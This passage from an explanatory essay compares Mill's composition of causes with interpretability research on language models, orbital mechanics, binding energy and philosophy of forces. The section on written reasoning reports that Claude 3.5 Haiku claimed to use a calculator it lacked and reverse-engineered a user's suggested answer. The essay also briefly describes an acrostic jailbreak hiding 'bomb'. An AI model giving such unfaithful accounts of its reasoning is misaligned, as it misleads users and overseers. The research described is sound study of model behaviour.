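Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company had released in October 2024. Haiku correctly completed the prompt with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training.

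They described Haiku's activity in terms of *features*, which are patterns of activation that tend to appear on text about one kind of thing. A group of Texas-related features represented the middle step. One of them was most active on text about the state's law and government. Other groups corresponded to Dallas, to the word "capital", to naming a capital, and to producing the word "Austin".

They first suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the "Austin" group but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The choice of state and the step of naming its capital could therefore be disrupted separately.

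To swap the state, the researchers ran Haiku on the Oakland prompt and found the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, and the researchers had inserted a state, not a capital, so the second half of the chain must have supplied the capital. Similar swaps worked with places that were not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

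The swap experiment follows Mill's advice to study the middle step. The rule "Dallas leads to Austin" covers only one city, but the link from a state to its capital also worked when the researchers supplied a state that the prompt did not imply.

Lindsey and colleagues also found connections that ran directly from the Dallas features to "Austin", bypassing Texas. Mill's rule about how often a chain fails does not apply when there are two routes. If the direct route were strong enough, the model could still answer correctly when the Texas step failed, and a run of correct answers would not show which route had produced them.

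Mill's arithmetic can also overestimate how often a chain holds. By that arithmetic, a chain should nearly always hold if each of its links does. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step chains and tested each step as a separate question. Qwen3-1.7B answered both steps of every chain correctly, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. The other two models did almost the same, with 12 and 11. The likely explanation is that the second step starts from a different place in the two tests. The separate question has the word "Denmark" in the prompt, but when the combined question asks for the capital of Hamlet's country, the network has to produce something equivalent internally, early enough for later layers to use it. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, "Denmark".

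An intermediate step can also come well before the word it affects. Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect. They found such features in about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the rest involved no planning or their method had missed it.

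### How an attribution graph is built

To find the steps from Dallas to Austin, the Anthropic researchers used *attribution graphs*, diagrams of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It uses features because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read.

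They therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the original's MLP layers using many more units, called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalised differences between the imitated and real outputs, and also penalised feature activity so that few features would be active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. People labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely.

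Replacing the real MLP layers with the imitations gives a substitute for the model that is easier to read but not very accurate. For a small 18-layer test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues had left out the prompts on which the original was wrong or was more than 80% confident.

For each prompt, they build a corrected version of the substitute model. At every layer and position, they add an *error term* equal to the difference between the original model's values and the substitute's. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each position) and the scaling in the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that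 the two work in the same way.

Once those values are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simply the activation of the earlier feature times a weight. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, the line between them in the graph has a strength of 1.5. The total input to the Texas feature is the sum of the strengths of all the lines that run into it, and the feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold.

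Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software removes the features and lines with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines often remain. Researchers then group related features by hand, and "Texas" in the chain from Dallas to Austin is one such group.

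### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, and say that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The imitation of Haiku's MLP layers had a normalised error of 21.7%. This error goes into the error terms, which have no incoming lines, so any chain that leads back to one stops there. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it. Nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

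Attention is a larger gap, because the method fixes the attention patterns without explaining them. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". A well-known type of attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier and copies it. The graph for this prompt shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct date, but left out how the model had recognised the date as correct.

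Holding attention fixed can reverse the result of an experiment. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Haiku had started to comply with a dangerous request and then refused at the start of a new sentence. Switching off the features that marked a new sentence made Haiku refuse more directly when attention was held fixed, but made it continue complying when attention could change.

A graph therefore supplies hypotheses that experiments on the original model have to test. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence the graph had predicted. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew quickly over further layers. Some results also matched the hypothesis only in part. Haiku seemed to add 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along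 separate paths. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had worked out the last digit from 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

Anthropic released software for making these graphs in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, says that they "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, then replicated and extended the method on other models. Some later work has gone back to neurons. Yavuz discusses a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which used a graph to find 18 neurons connected with *The Lion King* in the much larger Qwen3-32B. With those neurons removed, the model answered "Simba" to a riddle about Scar, and the probability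 of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead.

Yavuz accepts that this was a real causal experiment but asks how many of the neurons it needed. Yavuz's own study used groups of twelve neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to reverse the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Of the 28 chains that a full group of twelve could reverse, 17 could also be reversed by either of two subsets with no neurons in common, so neither subset can be called the only middle step. Such pairs were more common when the model initially had only a slight preference for the right answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

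### Several accounts of the same behaviour

Several reaction mechanisms can predict the same rate law. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether neural networks have the same problem. They call it a lack of *identifiability*, meaning that several explanations that contradict one another all meet the same standard for a good explanation.

They trained a network small enough to check every possibility, with six neurons in two layers of three, to compute "exclusive or". This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one is 1. There is more than one way to compute it from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds.

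In one of two searches, Méloux and colleagues looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give every right answer after everything else has been deleted. They found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all.

The other search began with two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that could stand for the steps of each. The test was the same kind of swap as the one from Texas to California. When a step in the procedure is changed and the corresponding change is made in the neurons, the procedure and the network should give the same output every time. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 different placements.

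The disagreement is somewhat smaller than it appears from the numbers, because a network with six neurons cannot contain 85 unrelated mechanisms, so most of the circuits must overlap heavily. But the two procedures differ in their intermediate steps, and even a test based on intervention could not distinguish between them.

As the two layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the procedure search. The circuit search found more than one explanation for every network. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. More complicated behaviour excludes more explanations, as the odd rate law for hydrogen bromide did. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there is little behaviour to test an explanation against. A language model's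 behaviour is far richer, which should exclude more explanations, but the model also has far more parts to build them from.

Whether it matters that different accounts fit the same network depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Any account that works is enough for predicting or controlling a network on familiar inputs. The choice of account matters more for predicting what the network will do on a new kind of input, because accounts that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree there.

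Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation. They ran an automatic circuit search on five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, using a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and has to produce D. Some runs used common words and others used rare ones. The 75 resulting circuits looked different for different kinds of word. Yet the connections that seemed special to one kind also helped with the others, and in the four larger models a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word gave different circuits, because when two connections can do the same job, the search has to drop one of them, and which one it drops depends on small accidents.

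On this view, there is more than one valid list of parts, but there may be only one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, to check that their method could detect a real difference. The method found different circuits for the two rules, and these were not interchangeable.

Other results from 2026 limit how far one can generalise from the copying task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that differed in function as well as in their parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares separately trained networks instead of circuits within one network. Its thirty small networks read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All thirty were always right, but the smallest set of units that carried the running answer at least nine times in ten contained two units in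 ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. So a link found in one network need not have the same form in another, even if the two have identical test scores.

### Written reasoning as a step

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. It comes between the question and the answer and anyone can read it, but it may not be the intermediate link that explains the answer. The written steps can affect the answer, since every word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next one. But that text also includes the question, so the answer may depend on the question by a route that bypasses the steps. The steps may also have a different cause from the one they describe.

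In one of three arithmetic problems that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as it had written in its reasoning. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers could not rule out a real calculation in the part of the computation that the graph did not capture.

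The third problem asked Haiku to multiply the same cosine by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made Haiku less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed too and consistently arrived at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer, though Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

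A chain of thought can affect the answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from, so it is not enough to edit the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In the cosine problem, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 might well have changed the answer to 3. That would have confirmed the link from the written number to the answer, which was probably sound. The false link was the earlier one, from the cosine to the written number, and the researchers exposed it by changing the user's suggestion.

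Sometimes the text a model writes supplies an intermediate link that the network has not formed internally. In the case where Haiku began to comply with a dangerous request and then refused, the user had hidden the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The graph showed Haiku producing the letters separately, with no feature for the word they spelled. The features for that kind of request became strongly active only after Haiku had written a phrase about making a bomb, and they led to the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated one of these features as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse at once.

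These are single cases. Lindsey and colleagues call the arithmetic examples somewhat artificial, and they already had a good idea of what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku used the suggested answer, because that probably depended on attention. They hope such methods will eventually help auditors find reasoning that a model does not write down. For now, they think such an audit would very likely miss the part of the computation that mattered for safety, so an audit that found nothing would be only slight evidence that a model was safe.

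## Causes that add: gravitation

Mill's second sign that a law follows from simpler ones was that its cause has many parts. His clearest example was weight. The Earth pulls on every particle of a stone, and the stone's weight is the total of those pulls.

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill took his model from mechanics. He claimed that a body pushed north and east at the same time ends up where the two forces would have taken it one after the other. This is true only if something stops the body before the second force acts. Suppose each force would move the body one metre from rest in one second. Acting together for a second, they leave it one metre north and one metre east. If the northward force acts first, the body is moving north at two metres per second when that force stops. It keeps coasting north while the other force pushes it east for a second, and ends up three metres north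 and one metre east. The combined motion should be compared with the motion each force would produce alone over the same second.

The stream and the drain have a similar complication, which Mill mentioned in a footnote. He claimed that running both for half an hour has the same result as running the drain alone for half an hour and then the stream alone for half an hour. But water drains more slowly as the level falls and the pressure drops. With the stream off, the drain removes less in its half hour, so the reservoir ends up fuller than if both had run together. Mill thought this made no difference to the principle, and he was right about the rates. At every moment, the level changes by the inflow minus the outflow. But the outflow depends on the level, which depends on both causes, so the effects over half an hour do not quite add even though the rates do. The same is true of gravity,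 with much larger consequences.

### From particles to spheres

By Newton's law, two particles with masses *m* and *m*′ a distance *r* apart attract each other with a force of G*mm*′/*r*², where G is a constant. Each pull has a direction as well as a size, so we add pulls by drawing them as arrows, head to tail. The total is the arrow from the start of the first to the tip of the last.

The total pull depends on how the particles are arranged. For example, suppose two equal particles are two metres apart, and their pull is measured at a point two metres from their midpoint. If both particles are in line with that point, they are one metre and three metres from it, and together they pull 2.2 times as hard as their combined mass would from the midpoint. If the line joining them is at right angles to the line from the midpoint to the measuring point, they pull about 28% less hard than their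 combined mass would from the midpoint.

For a uniform sphere, these differences cancel exactly, and the sphere pulls on anything outside it as though all its mass were at its centre. Newton proved this geometrically. With calculus, the proof takes four steps:

1. Divide the sphere into thin shells, like the layers of an onion. Take one shell, with mass *m* and radius *a*, and a point P outside it at a distance *r* from the centre. Divide the shell into rings around the line from P to the centre, so that every particle in a ring is at the same distance *s* from P.
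2. The sideways pulls from opposite sides of a ring cancel. Only the part of each pull along the line remains, which is a fraction (*r*² + *s*² − *a*²)/2*rs* of the whole.
3. The ring between the distances *s* and *s* + d*s* has a mass of *ms* d*s*/2*ar*. Multiply this by G/*s*² and by the fraction from step 2. The ring's pull on one kilogram at P is then (G*m*/4*ar*²) × [1 + (*r*² − *a*²)/*s*²] d*s*.
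4. Add up the rings from the nearest, at *s* = *r* − *a*, to the farthest, at *s* = *r* + *a*. The first term in the square brackets contributes 2*a*, and so does the second. The total is (G*m*/4*ar*²) × 4*a* = G*m*/*r*².

A uniform spherical shell pulls on a body outside it as if all the shell's mass were at its centre. Since this holds for every shell, it holds for a sphere made of such shells, even if the density changes with depth. The result filled a gap in Newton's comparison of the Moon with a falling stone. The stone is next to some parts of the Earth and nearly 13,000 km from others, but the proof shows that they can all be treated as if they were about 6,400 km below it.

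The rule for a sphere's pull is a derivative law in Mill's sense, and it depends on both the inverse-square law and the body's spherical shape. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, a shell would pull harder than a point mass at its centre. The rule is also only approximate for a body that is not quite a sphere. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the orbits of low satellites by several degrees a day.

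### Why orbits do not add

Mill argued that a cause that keeps acting is equivalent to a series of similar causes acting one after another. A body dropped in a vacuum falls 16 feet in the first second and 48 in the next, because gravity adds the same amount of speed each second and the body keeps the speed it has already gained. These effects are easy to add because gravity's pull hardly changes over such a short fall.

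A planet's case is harder. The Sun's pull changes the planet's motion, the motion changes the planet's distance and direction from the Sun, and these determine the next pull. Mill described this loop clearly, and later textbooks give the exact condition for each kind of orbit. A body moving at speed *v* has *v*²/2 joules of energy of motion for each kilogram. Escaping from a mass M, starting at a distance *r*, takes GM/*r* joules per kilogram. So, unless the body is moving straight towards or away from M, its path depends on how *v*² compares with 2GM/*r*:

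- If *v*² is smaller, the path is an ellipse, which may be a circle.
- If they are equal, it is a parabola, and the body only just escapes.
- If *v*² is larger, it is a hyperbola, and the body escapes with speed to spare.

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the escape speed is about 42 km per second. A body there moving at right angles to the Sun's pull follows an almost circular orbit at 30 km per second. At 35, it travels out to 2.2 times the Earth's distance before turning back, and at 40, to 9.2 times. At 45, it never returns. Equal increases in speed have very unequal effects on the orbit.

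A change in the kind of effect is not enough to show that causes have stopped composing. An orbit can change from a closed curve to an open one while the forces go on adding exactly as before. This complicates Mill's view that effects stop being proportional to their causes at the precise point where causes stop composing. In his example, some heat makes a body expand, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it.

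Planets move in ellipses because of their speeds as well as the law of gravity. Mill knew of no reason why they should have those speeds. Part of the reason is that anything moving fast enough to escape the Sun would have left long ago, so only slower bodies still orbit it. An object from outside the Solar System can pass the Sun on a hyperbola, as 'Oumuamua was doing when astronomers discovered it in 2017.

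### Three bodies

The motion of two bodies that attract each other is a manageable problem, because one can treat the pair as a single body moving around a fixed centre. If both are perfect spheres and nothing else disturbs them, they repeat the same ellipses forever under Newton's law.

When there is a third body, the pull on each body depends on where the other two are. The law is the same, and the total force on each body is still an exact sum. But a small displacement of one body slightly changes its pull on the others, which moves them, and their new positions change the pull on the first. In many arrangements, a small error in the starting positions therefore grows by a roughly constant factor in each period. Mathematicians call such motion *chaotic*. Henri Poincaré found it in the three-body problem around 1890.

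The Solar System is chaotic too, though slowly. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar published calculations in which errors in the positions of the inner planets grew about tenfold every 10 million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows in 100 million years to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit that far ahead, even though physicists know the law of every force involved.

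Simulations can still give a rough idea of how likely some events in the distant future are, though they cannot show which future will happen. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, with starting orbits for Mercury that differed by less than a millimetre from one simulation to the next. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun.

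### What the leftovers revealed

Over a few decades, the planets disturb one another so little that their separate effects on an orbit very nearly add. Astronomers can therefore calculate how far each known planet should shift another, subtract these shifts from what they observe, and study what remains. Mill recommended this general procedure, which he called the Method of Residues.

Uranus, discovered in 1781, did not follow the path that astronomers calculated from the pulls of the Sun, Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was responsible, and used the discrepancy to calculate its position. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

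Le Verrier's calculation predicted the planet's position in the sky much better than its distance or mass. His planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and had about 36 times the Earth's mass. Neptune is 30 times as far away and has only 17 times the Earth's mass. The calculation could still give nearly the right position because a heavier planet farther out could disturb Uranus in nearly the same way over the years in question. So the residue showed that a cause was missing and where to look for it, but left the planet's distance and mass uncertain.

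Mercury's orbit also left a residue. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The other planets' pulls account for about 532 of these, leaving 43. At 43 arcseconds a century, the point would take about three million years to circle the Sun once, but the discrepancy was still far too large to be a measurement error.

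Le Verrier, who had found most of this excess by 1859, again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched there for a planet, which they called Vulcan, but never confirmed one. Others tried changing the law. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's excess would follow if gravity weakened with the distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. Better calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled out this exponent. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from his new theory of gravity, *general relativity*, without adjusting anything to fit them.

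Astronomers explained the residue in Uranus's motion by adding a planet under Newton's law, which corrected what Mill calls the collocation. To explain Mercury's residue, they kept the same bodies and replaced the law. Le Verrier could not have told from the size or form of the residues which correction each one required, and his success with Neptune gave him good reason to expect, wrongly, that an unknown body was also disturbing Mercury.

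Einstein's theory also limits Mill's example, because gravitational fields do not simply add in general relativity. Energy is a source of gravity, and bringing two masses together changes their total energy, so the field of the pair is not the sum of the fields that each would have alone. The departure is tiny where gravity is weak, of the order of two parts in a million at the Sun's surface, but it still matters for Mercury's orbit. In the framework that physicists generally use to compare theories of gravity, one number measures how far gravity departs from simple addition. Setting that number to zero and keeping the rest of Einstein's theory raises Mercury's predicted excess precession from 43 to about 57 arcseconds a century.

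Gravitational effects are far from additive when black holes merge. In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged. Physicists estimated their masses at about 36 and 29 times the Sun's, and the mass of the black hole they formed at 62. The waves carried away the other three solar masses as energy.

### Does a compound weigh what its elements weigh?

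Mill thought that weights add even in chemistry, where he expected most properties not to. A compound weighs as much as the elements in it, and if both are moved farther from the Earth, their weights change together and, he wrote, "always remain precisely equal".

Water has slightly less mass than the hydrogen and oxygen that formed it, because the heat that escapes during the reaction carries mass away. Energy *E* has mass *m* = *E*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Making 18 grams of liquid water releases about 286,000 joules of heat. Dividing by *c*², which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ m²/s², gives 3.2 × 10⁻¹² kg, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ grams. This is about 2 parts in 10 billion of the water's mass, too small a difference for any chemist of Mill's day to measure.

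The figure depends on what counts as a part. Hydrogen and oxygen gas already consist of atoms bound in pairs. Compared with entirely separate atoms, water is lighter by about 6 parts in 10 billion.

The difference between the mass of a whole and the total mass of its parts is easy to measure in atomic nuclei. A helium-4 atom contains two protons, two neutrons and two electrons. Two hydrogen atoms and two free neutrons contain the same particles and together have a mass of 4.0330 atomic mass units. The helium atom has a mass of 4.0026, which is about 0.75% less. Four hydrogen atoms have about 0.7% more mass than the one helium atom the Sun makes from them, and this difference is the source of sunlight.

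Counting the mass that the heat or light carries away restores the balance. Total energy is conserved, but some of it belongs to the arrangement of the parts and not to any part separately. Mill's rule about weight is an extremely good approximation in chemistry because chemical bonds involve so little energy compared with the energy equivalent of the atoms' mass.

### Are the separate forces real?

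We can measure the effects of the stream and the drain separately by putting a meter on each pipe. But a body that two forces push at once has only one acceleration. Philosophers disagree about whether both forces exist in that case, or only their total, the *resultant*.

Cartwright (1983), in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, argues that the separate forces do not exist. Her example is a pair of bodies that have both mass and electric charge. Newton's law gives one force between them, Coulomb's law of electricity gives another, and the actual force is neither. Inside an atom, the electric force is so much stronger than gravity that the law of gravitation does not even approximately describe the actual force. Adding the condition "if no other forces are at work" would make the law true, but it would then no longer help to explain cases where other forces are at work, which are the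 cases physicists mostly need it for. Cartwright regards adding forces as a step in people's calculations and only a metaphor for what happens in nature.

She also rejects Mill's account of a body that one force pushes north and another pushes east. The body travels north-east and never due north, so in her view its motion has no northward part. When two equal forces pull a body in opposite directions, it stays where it is, and she finds it absurd to say that it has moved several feet each way. The second case is more persuasive, because a navigator would happily say that a ship sailing north-east had gone so many miles north and so many east, but nobody would say that a ship at anchor had gone ten miles each way.

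Lewis Creary had replied to an earlier version of the essay by separating two kinds of law. Laws of influence, such as Newton's and Coulomb's, state which forces are present. Laws of action state what those forces do together. On this account, the separate forces are real, the laws that describe them are true, and the resultant is only a mathematical convenience. Cartwright conceded that Creary might well be right about forces, but she objected that few other sciences have a general law of action. For instance, one law describes how a substance spreads through a liquid when its concentration is uneven. If the temperature is also uneven, it causes a further flow, and scientists add a term to the law for this case. The added term does not show how to combine other pairs of causes. A colleague in engineering told Cartwright that the available methods of statistical mechanics could not handle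 90% of engineering systems.

Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright's conclusion but finds gaps in her reasoning. Cartwright's objection to Mill concerns motions, and even if a northward motion is not part of a north-easterly one, a northward force might still be part of a north-easterly force. Wilson argues instead that, by Newton's second law, the resultant is enough to produce the body's acceleration, and that the separate forces, acting together, also seem to be enough. If all these forces exist and the resultant is distinct from the others, then every such acceleration is caused twice over, which is hard to believe.

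Wilson argues that separate forces do not make up a resultant the way bricks make up a wall. If a force of 5 units pulls east and one of 4 units pulls west, the resultant is 1 unit east, and neither 5 nor 4 can be a part of 1. She also rejects the view that the separate forces produce the resultant, which then moves the body. Her reason is that each force can move a body directly when it acts alone, so presumably it can also do so when other forces are acting. This step is weaker than the rest, because a force that acts alone is itself the resultant, so that case does not settle how the force works in combination with others.

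If we must give up either the separate forces or the resultant, Wilson would give up the separate forces. She points out that *F* = *ma* contains a single force, and that a person on a spinning fairground ride feels one push, not several. The first point is not strong, since many textbooks write the law with an explicit sum on the left. A case that Wilson herself discusses poses a difficulty for the second. Two arm wrestlers rest their hands against each other, and then both push equally hard. The resultant on each hand is zero both before and after they start pushing, yet the wrestlers feel a great difference.

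A rope in a tied tug of war raises the same problem without involving anyone's feelings. The resultant force on the rope and on any section of it is zero, but the rope is taut and may snap. *The Composition of Forces* (Massin 2017) accommodates such cases by holding that forces cause either accelerations or stresses. On that view, the separate forces and the resultant can both be real without duplicating each other's effects. Rowbottom also defends the separate forces, citing how physicists arrived at the concept of force and how they measure forces.

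The rope seems to be good evidence that something besides the resultant is present, but not that this something is a set of forces. Wilson does not deny that several influences are at work when gravity and electricity act together, and she discusses a view on which each influence operates without producing a force of its own. All of these views predict the same motions. On all of them, removing the charge from one of Cartwright's two bodies also changes the total force by exactly the amount in Coulomb's law, whatever the bodies' masses, and this is the fact that matters for deriving a whole from its parts.

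## Measuring how far a joint effect departs from the sum

Gravity and electricity add because an electric charge contributes the same force whatever the bodies' masses are. We can test any two causes, A and B, in the same way, by measuring A's effect with and without B and comparing the results.

Suppose an outcome is 10 with neither cause, 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 60 with both. A adds 10 when B is absent and 30 when B is present, so the presence of B changes A's effect by 20. This 20 is the *interaction*. Starting from B gives the same number, since B adds 20 without A and 40 with it. If f stands for the outcome, then:

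interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

In the example, that is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20. The starting 10 is added back because f(A) and f(B) both include it, so subtracting both removes it once too often. Mill's composition of causes amounts to the claim that the interaction is zero. A positive interaction means the causes reinforce each other, while a negative one often means they overlap, as when either of two heaters could warm a room on its own.

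### Three causes or more

Adding a third cause, C, gives eight possible combinations. The last column of the table shows what is left of each combination's outcome after subtracting the terms for all the smaller combinations inside it.

| Causes present | Outcome | Term |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 5 |
| A and B | 60 | 20 |
| A and C | 25 | 0 |
| B and C | 35 | 0 |
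| A, B and C | 80 | 15 |

C adds 5 on its own, and also 5 to A or to B. But it adds 20 when A and B are both present, and the extra 15 is a three-way interaction. The formula for it is:

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none)

For a set T of any size, the rule is to add up (−1)^(|T|−|R|) × f(R) over every subset R of T, including T itself and the empty set, where |T| and |R| are the numbers of causes in each. Mathematicians call this *Möbius inversion*. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to parts removed from a language model, including a group of attention heads. Removing these heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

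The terms always add up to the outcome exactly, because each term is defined as whatever the terms for fewer parts leave over. This is true however much the parts interact, so being able to write an outcome this way is no evidence that they act separately. Rewriting eight outcomes as eight terms saves work only if most of the terms are close to zero. Chemists hope for this when they expand the energy of a cluster of water molecules, as do meteorologists when they separate the factors in a simulated storm.

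### Choosing the quantity, scale, baseline and parts

The size of an interaction depends on the quantity measured. The gravitational forces that two planets exert on a third add exactly, but their effects on its orbit do not.

The interaction also depends on the scale. In the two-cause example, it is 20 on the original scale. But A doubles the outcome whether or not B is present, and B triples it whether or not A is, so on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the interaction is log 60 − log 20 − log 30 + log 10 = 0.

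Which scale to use depends on the question. Suppose the numbers are cases of an illness per thousand people, and a health service can protect only some people from A. Protecting people who are also exposed to B prevents 30 cases per thousand, compared with 10 for everyone else, so the raw scale shows whom to protect first. For predicting A's effect in a place where the illness is half as common, "A doubles the risk" might be a better guide than "A adds ten cases", though only data from that place could confirm this.

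For language models, effects are often measured in either logits or probabilities. If a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, and two components each raise the first token's logit by 2, their effects on the logit add exactly. The token's probability is 50% with neither component, 88% with either alone and 98% with both, which is an interaction of −28 percentage points. The second component has less effect on the probability because there is little room left above 88%.

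A change of scale cannot remove every interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. Any change of scale that keeps larger numbers larger also preserves this reversal, so the effects of age and alcohol do not add on any such scale.

Whether a joint effect is more or less than the sum also depends on the baseline. Suppose that, when neither part is present, adding A contributes 10, adding B contributes 20, and adding both contributes 50, which is more than the sum of 30. When both are already present, removing A loses 30, removing B loses 40, and removing both loses 50, which is less than the sum of 70. People who study an animal or a trained network usually use the second baseline, because they start with a complete system and remove things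 from it.

Activation patching has the same ambiguity. In the earlier Dallas and Oakland example, overwriting a component in the Dallas run lowered the score by 5. Suppose copying its Dallas activation into the Oakland run raises the score by only 2. The difference of 3 is the interaction between the component and the paths that go around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used both measures to rank attention heads by importance. The rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) for prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For a task with less similar prompts, in a larger model, the correlation was as low as 0.10.

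Finally, an interaction depends on how we divide the system into parts. If A and B were always present or absent together, we would probably count them as one part with an effect of 50, and there would be no interaction to measure. So the question of whether the whole is the sum of its parts has no answer until we have chosen the quantity, scale, baseline and division into parts.

### When a property is a mere aggregate

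The philosopher William Wimsatt set a stricter standard than a zero interaction between two causes. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, lists four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be a mere aggregate of its parts' properties. Mass meets all of them, apart from the tiny changes due to binding energy, and so does net electric charge. Other properties fail:

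- **Swapping.** Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for equivalent ones, must leave the property unchanged. The total amplification of a chain of real amplifiers fails this. Suppose one multiplies a signal by ten but cannot put out more than 5 volts, and another doubles it and can put out 20. A 1-volt signal comes out at 10 volts if it goes through the first one first, and at 5 volts in the other order.
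- **Changing size.** Adding or removing parts must change only the amount of the property. A lump of fissionable material fails this when it reaches its critical mass, because a chain reaction that would have died out can then sustain itself.
- **Regrouping.** Taking the system apart and putting it together again must make no difference. The stability of a pile of rocks fails this, as anyone who has tried to rebuild one knows.
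- **No cooperation or inhibition.** The parts must not help or hinder one another in producing the property. Volume fails this when salt dissolves in water.

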